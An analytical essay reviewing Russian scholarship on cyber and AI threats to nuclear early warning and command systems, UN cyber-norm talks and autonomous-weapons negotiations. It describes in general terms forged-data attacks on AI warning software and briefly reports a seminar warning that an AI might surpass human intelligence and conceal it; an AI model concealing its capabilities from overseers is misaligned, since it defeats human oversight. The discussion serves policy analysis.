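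A third party that wanted to provoke a war and had learned how the software recognises a launch could break into the data link and insert a signal that the software would classify as five missiles. Karasev calls this a "hybrid" attack, in which the intruder changes or replaces the data, and the operator misjudges the situation and acts on the mistake. It would be just as serious if an attacker could make real missiles look like sunlight, because that attacker might destroy the other side's forces before they left the ground and so would have a strong incentive to strike first.

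The officers may still discover the forgery if they have radars that the intruder has not reached. But they may not have time to use them if the false signal shows missiles from a submarine close to the coast, only minutes away. The AI's speed does not help then, because it only delivers the false warning sooner. Karasev considers attacks on AI especially dangerous in such time-critical operations because there is little time for verification.

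Much of this danger comes from launch policy. A state prepared to absorb a strike before retaliating could wait to see whether anything landed. Karasev says that analysis should consider whether a country plans a first strike, launch-on-warning or a delayed second strike, but he does not consider how the same AI failure would play out under each policy. If he had, he might have concluded that giving up launch-on-warning would do more for stability than making the AI secure. States that fear for their land-based missiles would be reluctant to give up launch-on-warning, particularly if they also feared for their submarines.

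### Weaknesses in nuclear command systems

Karasev admits that secrecy makes it difficult to assess the overall threat of intrusion into such systems. He argues that specialised military systems are harder to attack than commercial ones because they usually have a closed design, have no connection to public networks, and often use components too old to contain many hidden functions. As evidence of their age, he states that the systems the US Defense Department used in 2016 were 53 years old on average.

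This is a mistake. *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, gives 53 years as the age of a single Pentagon system. The auditors had asked each agency for its three oldest systems, and the Pentagon's other two were 52 and 45 years old. They did not calculate an average for the department.

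Despite the error, the audit supports Karasev's point about nuclear command, though not about the Pentagon as a whole. The 53-year-old system, which dated from 1963, coordinated US nuclear forces. It ran on a computer from the 1970s and used eight-inch floppy disks.

Karasev believes that this protection is disappearing. Replacing old parts can introduce new flaws, and the United States was updating its command systems while Russia's missile forces expected to switch completely to digital data transmission by 2020. Isolation from the internet does not guarantee security either. Karasev cites a 2017 study of Britain's nuclear submarines, whose control systems reportedly used a modified version of the commercial operating system Windows XP. Officials said that isolation at sea reduced the risk, but the study described attacks that need no outside connection, such as installing malicious software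 during maintenance.

His argument about early-warning satellites is more speculative. The security company Symantec had found attackers targeting computers that monitored and controlled satellites, and Karasev infers that warning systems are also at risk. Military warning satellites may be much better protected than the systems those attackers targeted, so the finding shows that some attackers are interested in satellites, but not that they could forge a missile warning.

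The best evidence he cites is GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). GAO reported that nearly all major weapon programmes that underwent operational testing between 2012 and 2017 had flaws that could endanger their missions. One two-person test team gained access to a system in an hour and full control within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens in real time. A third displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. These tests show that intruders can control what an operator sees, which is the central step in Karasev's "hybrid" attack, although none of these testers forged a missile warning.

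The operators' reactions are at least as worrying. In one test they did not suspect an attack when the system went down, because it often crashed without explanation. In another, the intrusion alarm was always red, so nobody paid attention to it.

The systems were still in development, and their makers could correct the flaws before the armed forces received them. In one programme, though, they had corrected only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment. GAO also thought that the tests had missed many weaknesses, because testers usually had days or weeks, while a determined adversary could spend years. GAO did not name the weapons, but Karasev, citing *The New York Times*, adds that they included new American submarines and missiles intended for the nuclear forces.

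### Who makes the decision

Karasev uses three American definitions to describe how much a military system may do by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or groups of targets that a person has selected. A human-supervised autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, but an operator can stop it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

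Karasev says that nuclear command systems can also be classed as "intelligent combat systems". He expects more autonomy to reduce human errors but increase errors in receiving and interpreting data. However, software used to warn a president of incoming missiles falls outside all three American definitions because it doesn't select targets or fire weapons, even though its warnings could determine whether a war begins.

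Stefanovich more usefully distinguishes AI on board weapons from AI that supports decisions, and he includes early warning in the second group. He expects AI to be used widely over the next decade to analyse satellite and radar data. In 2020 Karasev could only infer such plans from 2018 Pentagon documents that called for better "decision support". By late 2024, Stefanovich notes, the head of US Strategic Command was saying openly that AI would enhance nuclear command and control, and the company Anduril had a contract for software to process military satellite data.

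He therefore finds it "rather cynical" of Washington to press other countries for meaningful human control over nuclear weapons. The charge is weak, because a government can let software sort satellite data and still leave the decision to launch to people. He raises a better objection in a footnote, noting that people often approve what AI systems suggest and citing Israel's use of the Lavender software to designate targets in Gaza. An officer with three minutes to decide may do the same, which would make human control largely nominal. Karasev also quotes the researchers Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, who conclude that "some remainder of human slowness is a good thing" when strategic stability is under threat.

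Stefanovich also expects people to learn the limits of AI gradually as they use it more. That is reasonable for logistics, where mistakes are frequent and visible, but less reassuring for nuclear warning, where the decisive event has never happened and a single mistake could be fatal. In *Promise or Peril?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, McCauley (2026) expects AI to affect how leaders think about, prepare for and decide on war in general, beyond nuclear command.

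Karasev's description of AI has dated considerably. By late 2026 the leading models write software, prove mathematical theorems and carry out long tasks as agents, choosing many of the intermediate steps themselves. They are much too general for his "weak" category, but nobody has shown that they have the self-awareness he associates with real intelligence. Some Russian experts now worry about a different danger. At a Moscow seminar in December 2025, Yulia Tseshkovskaya warned that a system might surpass human intelligence and conceal the fact, according to PIR Center's *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of International Security* (2025). Karasev made the more modest forecast that a battle between two AIs, even "weak" ones, could soon move from science fiction to reality. He did not say what would count as such a battle, so the forecast is hard to test, but it is more plausible than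 it was in 2020 because models can now write software and work through long tasks.

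## Rules and arms control for cyberspace and autonomous weapons

Karasev follows two sets of UN talks, one on the security of computer networks and one on autonomous weapons. He largely shares the official Russian view that voluntary norms for networks are not enough, but he criticises the leading military powers, including Russia, for refusing a binding ban on autonomous weapons.

### The UN talks on computer networks

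In September 1998 Russia warned the UN about the danger of "information wars". Karasev writes that the General Assembly has expressed concern about such threats in resolutions every year since. Romashkina, Markov and Stefanovich (2023), in the IMEMO monograph *Information Technologies and International Security*, report that Russia had asked governments to consider banning the development of dangerous information weapons. The resolution that states adopted in December 1998 was narrower than Russia's proposal, leaving out the ban, the term "information weapon" and any mention of military use. From 2005 to 2008 the United States was the only country to vote against the annual Russian text.

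The detailed work fell to the UN Group of Governmental Experts (the cyber experts' group), a closed panel of 15 to 25 states that decides by consensus. Its first round ended in 2005 without a substantive report. Russia and several other countries wanted to discuss military uses of ICT, which the United States and its allies considered outside the group's subject. Russia also wanted to discuss the content of information, but the United States wanted to limit the talks to technical security.

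Karasev regards the group's 2015 report as one of its main achievements. Experts from 20 states, including Russia, the United States and China, agreed on norms of responsible state behaviour. He thinks two of them could also support nuclear stability. Under these norms, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of their obligations under international law, and they should protect their own.

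The norm against causing damage rules out only attacks that already violate international law, and states do not agree on which attacks do. It also does not mention nuclear command systems, so each government could decide for itself whether they count as critical infrastructure. A state that had hidden software in a rival's warning network could still claim it had not damaged anything.

The next round was meant to settle how to apply the norms, but it ended in June 2017 without a report. Karasev attributes this to contradictions between states. Romashkina and colleagues write that Russia, its BRICS partners and several other countries did not support the draft, and that one of the main disputes was over the right of self-defence against cyberattacks. Russia objected to states identifying the source of an attack without evidence. Russia therefore helped to stop talks that Karasev wanted to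 succeed, though for a reason he would probably accept, since he criticises public attribution.

In 2018 the General Assembly set up a new cyber experts' group sponsored by the United States and a Russian-sponsored open-ended working group that any UN member could join. The Russian resolution passed by 119 votes to 45. Karasev called the groups "competing associations", but later noted that each sponsor also took part in the other's group. Both groups finished in 2021 with consensus reports. That December the General Assembly adopted a joint Russian-American resolution, which mentioned the possibility of additional binding obligations.

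Karasev saw the resolution as a success to build on. He believed that the meeting between Vladimir Putin and Joe Biden in June 2021 had helped the UN talks, and cited the successful end of both groups as evidence. But the summit cannot explain the open-ended group's success, because that group had adopted its report on 12 March, three months earlier. The summit may help to explain the December resolution.

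Bilateral contacts stopped in 2022. Romashkina and colleagues write that Washington withdrew "under the pretext" of Russia's military operation in Ukraine, presenting the full-scale invasion as an excuse rather than a cause. The UN talks continued in a second open-ended working group, where Russia and Western states still disagreed over whether humanitarian law applies in cyberspace, as Lumiste observed in *There and Back Again?* (2024).

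That group ended in July 2025 with a consensus report. States agreed to replace it with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which is also open to all UN members and decides by consensus. This gave Russia a lasting forum open to all members, as it preferred, but not a treaty.

### Why Karasev wants more than soft law

Karasev classes the UN norms as soft law, meaning rules that states have endorsed but that do not legally bind them. In his article for the *Journal of International Analytics*, he adds that there is no clear mechanism for applying them and that many of the necessary terms have no legal definition. His main example is borders, since states have not settled where theirs lie in the ICT environment or which part of it each is responsible for. He quotes the Russian professor Anatoly Streltsov, who argues that without recognised borders states cannot use sovereignty to fulfil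 their obligations in good faith.

Suppose attackers in one country rent a server in a second country from a company based in a third, and use it to shut down a hospital in a fourth. A government that has promised not to let anyone attack from its territory needs to know whether this promise covers the server. The server stands in a particular building, and governments already treat such machines as under their jurisdiction, as Russia does when it requires companies to store its citizens' data in Russia. The border problem is therefore narrower than Streltsov suggests, although it is real for data that a cloud company spreads over several countries.

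Undefined terms are a greater obstacle, and making the rules binding would not remove it, because states could argue about the meaning of "attack" in a treaty as they do now. States can also break binding rules, as Russia did when it invaded Ukraine despite the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. A treaty might still help, because negotiators would have to try to agree on definitions and governments would find a violation harder to excuse. But someone would have to establish that a violation had taken place, and Karasev complains that no international body can investigate cyberattacks. Creating one may matter more than making the norms binding.

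### Arms control with nothing to count

Cold War arms control dealt with objects that inspectors could count and satellites could photograph. The owner of a cyber weapon can copy it without limit and hide it on a small drive. Showing it to an inspector could make it useless, because the other side could then repair the flaw it exploits. In his foreword to the monograph by Romashkina and colleagues, the academician Alexei Arbatov writes that he currently sees no way to extend arms control to cyber weapons. Karasev does not answer this objection directly, but most of the measures he considers do not require counting software.

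**Export controls.** The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 member states, including Russia and the United States but not China. They agree on lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses, and each state controls exports of the listed items through its own licensing laws. In 2013 they added network surveillance systems and "intrusion software", which Karasev describes as a component of cyber weapons. In 2017 they exempted reporting a security flaw to those responsible for fixing it and sharing information needed to respond to a cyber incident. Karasev thinks these exemptions allow cyber weapons technology to spread in a "quasi-legal" way.

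Without the exceptions, a researcher in Berlin who found a dangerous flaw in an American program might need an export licence before explaining it to the manufacturer. The exceptions do not let the researcher sell the flaw to a foreign spy agency, because the recipient must be responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix.

Karasev's worry is more justified when the same organisation repairs flaws and uses them for intelligence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helps companies repair flaws, is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Karasev notes that GCHQ may keep flaws secret for intelligence use. The Wassenaar exceptions would not by themselves stop such an organisation from exploiting a flaw that a foreign researcher had reported in good faith.

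Officials who license exports examine only what exporters declare, so nobody has to count arsenals. Licensing can therefore work for companies that sell surveillance equipment openly. Export controls do little about the black market, which also concerns Karasev, because a criminal who emails a file to a foreign buyer declares nothing.

In September 2020 Putin proposed a global agreement in which states would make a political commitment not to launch a cyberstrike first. Karasev recommended in 2022 that states reconsider the idea, comparing it to the promise by some nuclear powers not to use nuclear weapons first. Russia dropped the Soviet Union's version of that promise in 1993.

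Inspectors cannot verify a promise about future conduct, whether it concerns nuclear or cyber weapons. The two kinds of promise differ more in how easily other states can recognize a violation. Nobody could overlook a nuclear explosion, but a power failure may be the result of a cyberattack or an accident. A government that mistook an accident for an attack could strike first while believing it was retaliating.

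States would also have to agree on what counts as a strike, since Karasev himself says cyberattacks happen every minute. If the term included placing hidden software in a foreign power station, the United States could hardly sign without giving up much of its strategy of persistent engagement. If it covered only physical damage, states could keep preparing attacks in each other's networks. A political commitment would also be soft law, which Karasev considers inadequate.

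In 2013 Vladimir Putin and Barack Obama agreed to set up a direct telephone line for cyber incidents, exchange warnings through the centres that already handled nuclear notifications, and establish contacts between the two countries' computer emergency teams. Karasev cites their joint statement as evidence that Russia and the United States could act without a multilateral agreement or common terminology. He treats the implementation of these measures as a separate question.

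These measures require no inspection, because each side only has to send and answer messages. In the autumn of 2016 the Obama administration used the nuclear channel to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. The message arrived but did not settle the dispute. Such a channel is most useful when both governments want to clear up a misunderstanding, for instance if a criminal group's software spreads from one country into the other's military networks. It helps much less when a government has ordered an operation and denies it.

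In 2020 Karasev gave priority to joint recommendations and frameworks for reducing third-party threats to nuclear command and control and to missile defence. This is his most promising proposal, because a terrorist group or third state that forged a missile warning would endanger both countries, and they could work against that danger without disclosing or giving up any cyber weapon.

Secrecy would limit how far the two governments could cooperate. To protect their warning systems together, each would have to tell the other, its most likely intruder, something about how its own system works. They could still promise to call each other at once if they found signs of intrusion, or practise their response on an invented system. But an agreement about third parties would not restrain the governments themselves, and either could disguise its own intrusion as someone else's.

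### Romashkina's broader regime

Natalia Romashkina, Karasev's colleague at IMEMO, is the lead author of the monograph, which proposes a control regime under the UN. The table compares its six parts with the measures Karasev considers.

| Part of the proposed regime | Closest measure in Karasev | Would states have to inspect software? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence- and security-building measures | The US-Russian steps of 2013 | No |
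| A ban on attacks against specified targets, especially nuclear ones | The 2015 norm on critical infrastructure | No, but they would have to identify attackers |
| Limits on offensive capabilities, or their renunciation | None | Yes |
| Controls on the spread of cyber weapons | Wassenaar | Only what exporters declare |
| Norms for preventing and ending cyber conflicts | The UN norms and the pledge not to strike first | No |
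| A convention against malicious use of ICT in the nuclear field | Joint protection against third parties | No, but they would have to identify attackers |

The counting objection applies fully only to limits on offensive capabilities, which Karasev does not propose. His list is less ambitious but more practical. Romashkina and colleagues concede that verifying limits on offensive capabilities "now may seem insoluble", but they are hopeful because crises have sometimes pushed states towards agreement.

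They also suggest that states agree on lists of critical nuclear infrastructure and treat any attempt to affect it through ICT as an attempted disarming strike, "with appropriate consequences" for the attacker. This rule is dangerous, though it might deter some intruders. A government that followed it literally could respond to a spy's intrusion, or to a third party's forgery, as if a nuclear war had begun. Karasev's proposal for joint protection would reduce the risk of that mistake.

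### Like-minded states or Washington

Karasev is inconsistent in 2020 about where negotiations should begin. He first says that wide international discussion is necessary. Then, because the UN talks have produced no concrete results, he writes that new agreements between individual countries may become possible "only after" like-minded groups have defined their own rules. But he immediately cites the 2013 statement as another possible path, and in his conclusion he recommends bilateral cooperation on the most pressing issues.

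He could be describing different tasks. General rules of conduct need shared definitions, which like-minded states can agree on more easily, but two nuclear powers can set up a telephone line without them. Even so, "only after" is still wrong, because Obama and Putin had already acted without such rules.

Starting with like-minded groups may make a wider agreement harder. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation had an agreement on information security by 2009, and NATO has developed its own cyber policy, but neither brought Russia and the United States closer to common terms. Karasev's evidence therefore supports starting with US-Russian talks on nuclear command systems, though these became much harder after the contacts of 2021 broke down.

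### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2016 the parties set up a separate group of experts on autonomous weapons.

Karasev takes three findings from that group's 2017 report: the CCW is an appropriate framework, humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, and states must ensure accountability for lethal action by any weapon their forces use. In 2018 the group added ten possible guiding principles, one of which he considers essential. Under it, states developing such weapons should consider protection against hacking and false data, as well as the risk that terrorists will acquire the weapons. The concern about false data is close to his own idea of cognitive attack.

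The experts did not settle the main dispute, which is whether autonomous weapons need a treaty. Governments that oppose one can argue that existing law already applies in full, so it is enough. Supporters can answer that commanders need more detailed rules to apply that law to a machine that chooses its own targets.

Karasev calls the refusal of several leading states, including the United States, Russia, Israel, South Korea and Australia, to conclude a binding ban on developing and producing autonomous weapons "a significant step backward". This is his clearest criticism of an official Russian position, although he reports Moscow's reasons without disputing them. In November 2018 the head of the Russian delegation, Vladimir Yermakov, doubted the prospects of the experts' group because no functioning weapons of this kind existed, states had not agreed on specifications or definitions, and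 their approaches differed widely.

These are weak reasons for refusing to negotiate. CCW members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before they were in general use, and states can settle definitions during negotiations. Russia's position is also hard to reconcile with its policy on cyberspace, where it demands binding rules even though the basic terms are undefined. According to Romashkina and colleagues, the United States is the one that wants to delay rules for cyberspace until states have more practical experience. Karasev does not comment on this reversal.

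Russia has continued to resist. In December 2024 it joined Belarus and North Korea in voting against further consultations on autonomous weapons, which the General Assembly approved by 166 to 3. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the CCW met in Geneva to consider a possible basis for a future agreement. *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) examined that prospect shortly before the meeting. By the middle of the conference 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

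The conference still failed to start treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

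Yermakov's point that no functioning weapons existed is much weaker now than it was in 2018. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said after the conference that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield. The consensus rule still lets Russia, or any other party, hold up a treaty within the CCW for as long as it wishes.

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate it elsewhere, as other governments did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Karasev described this route through like-minded states in 2020. Russia and the United States joined neither treaty, and a ban negotiated this way would probably leave out the military powers whose refusal he criticised.
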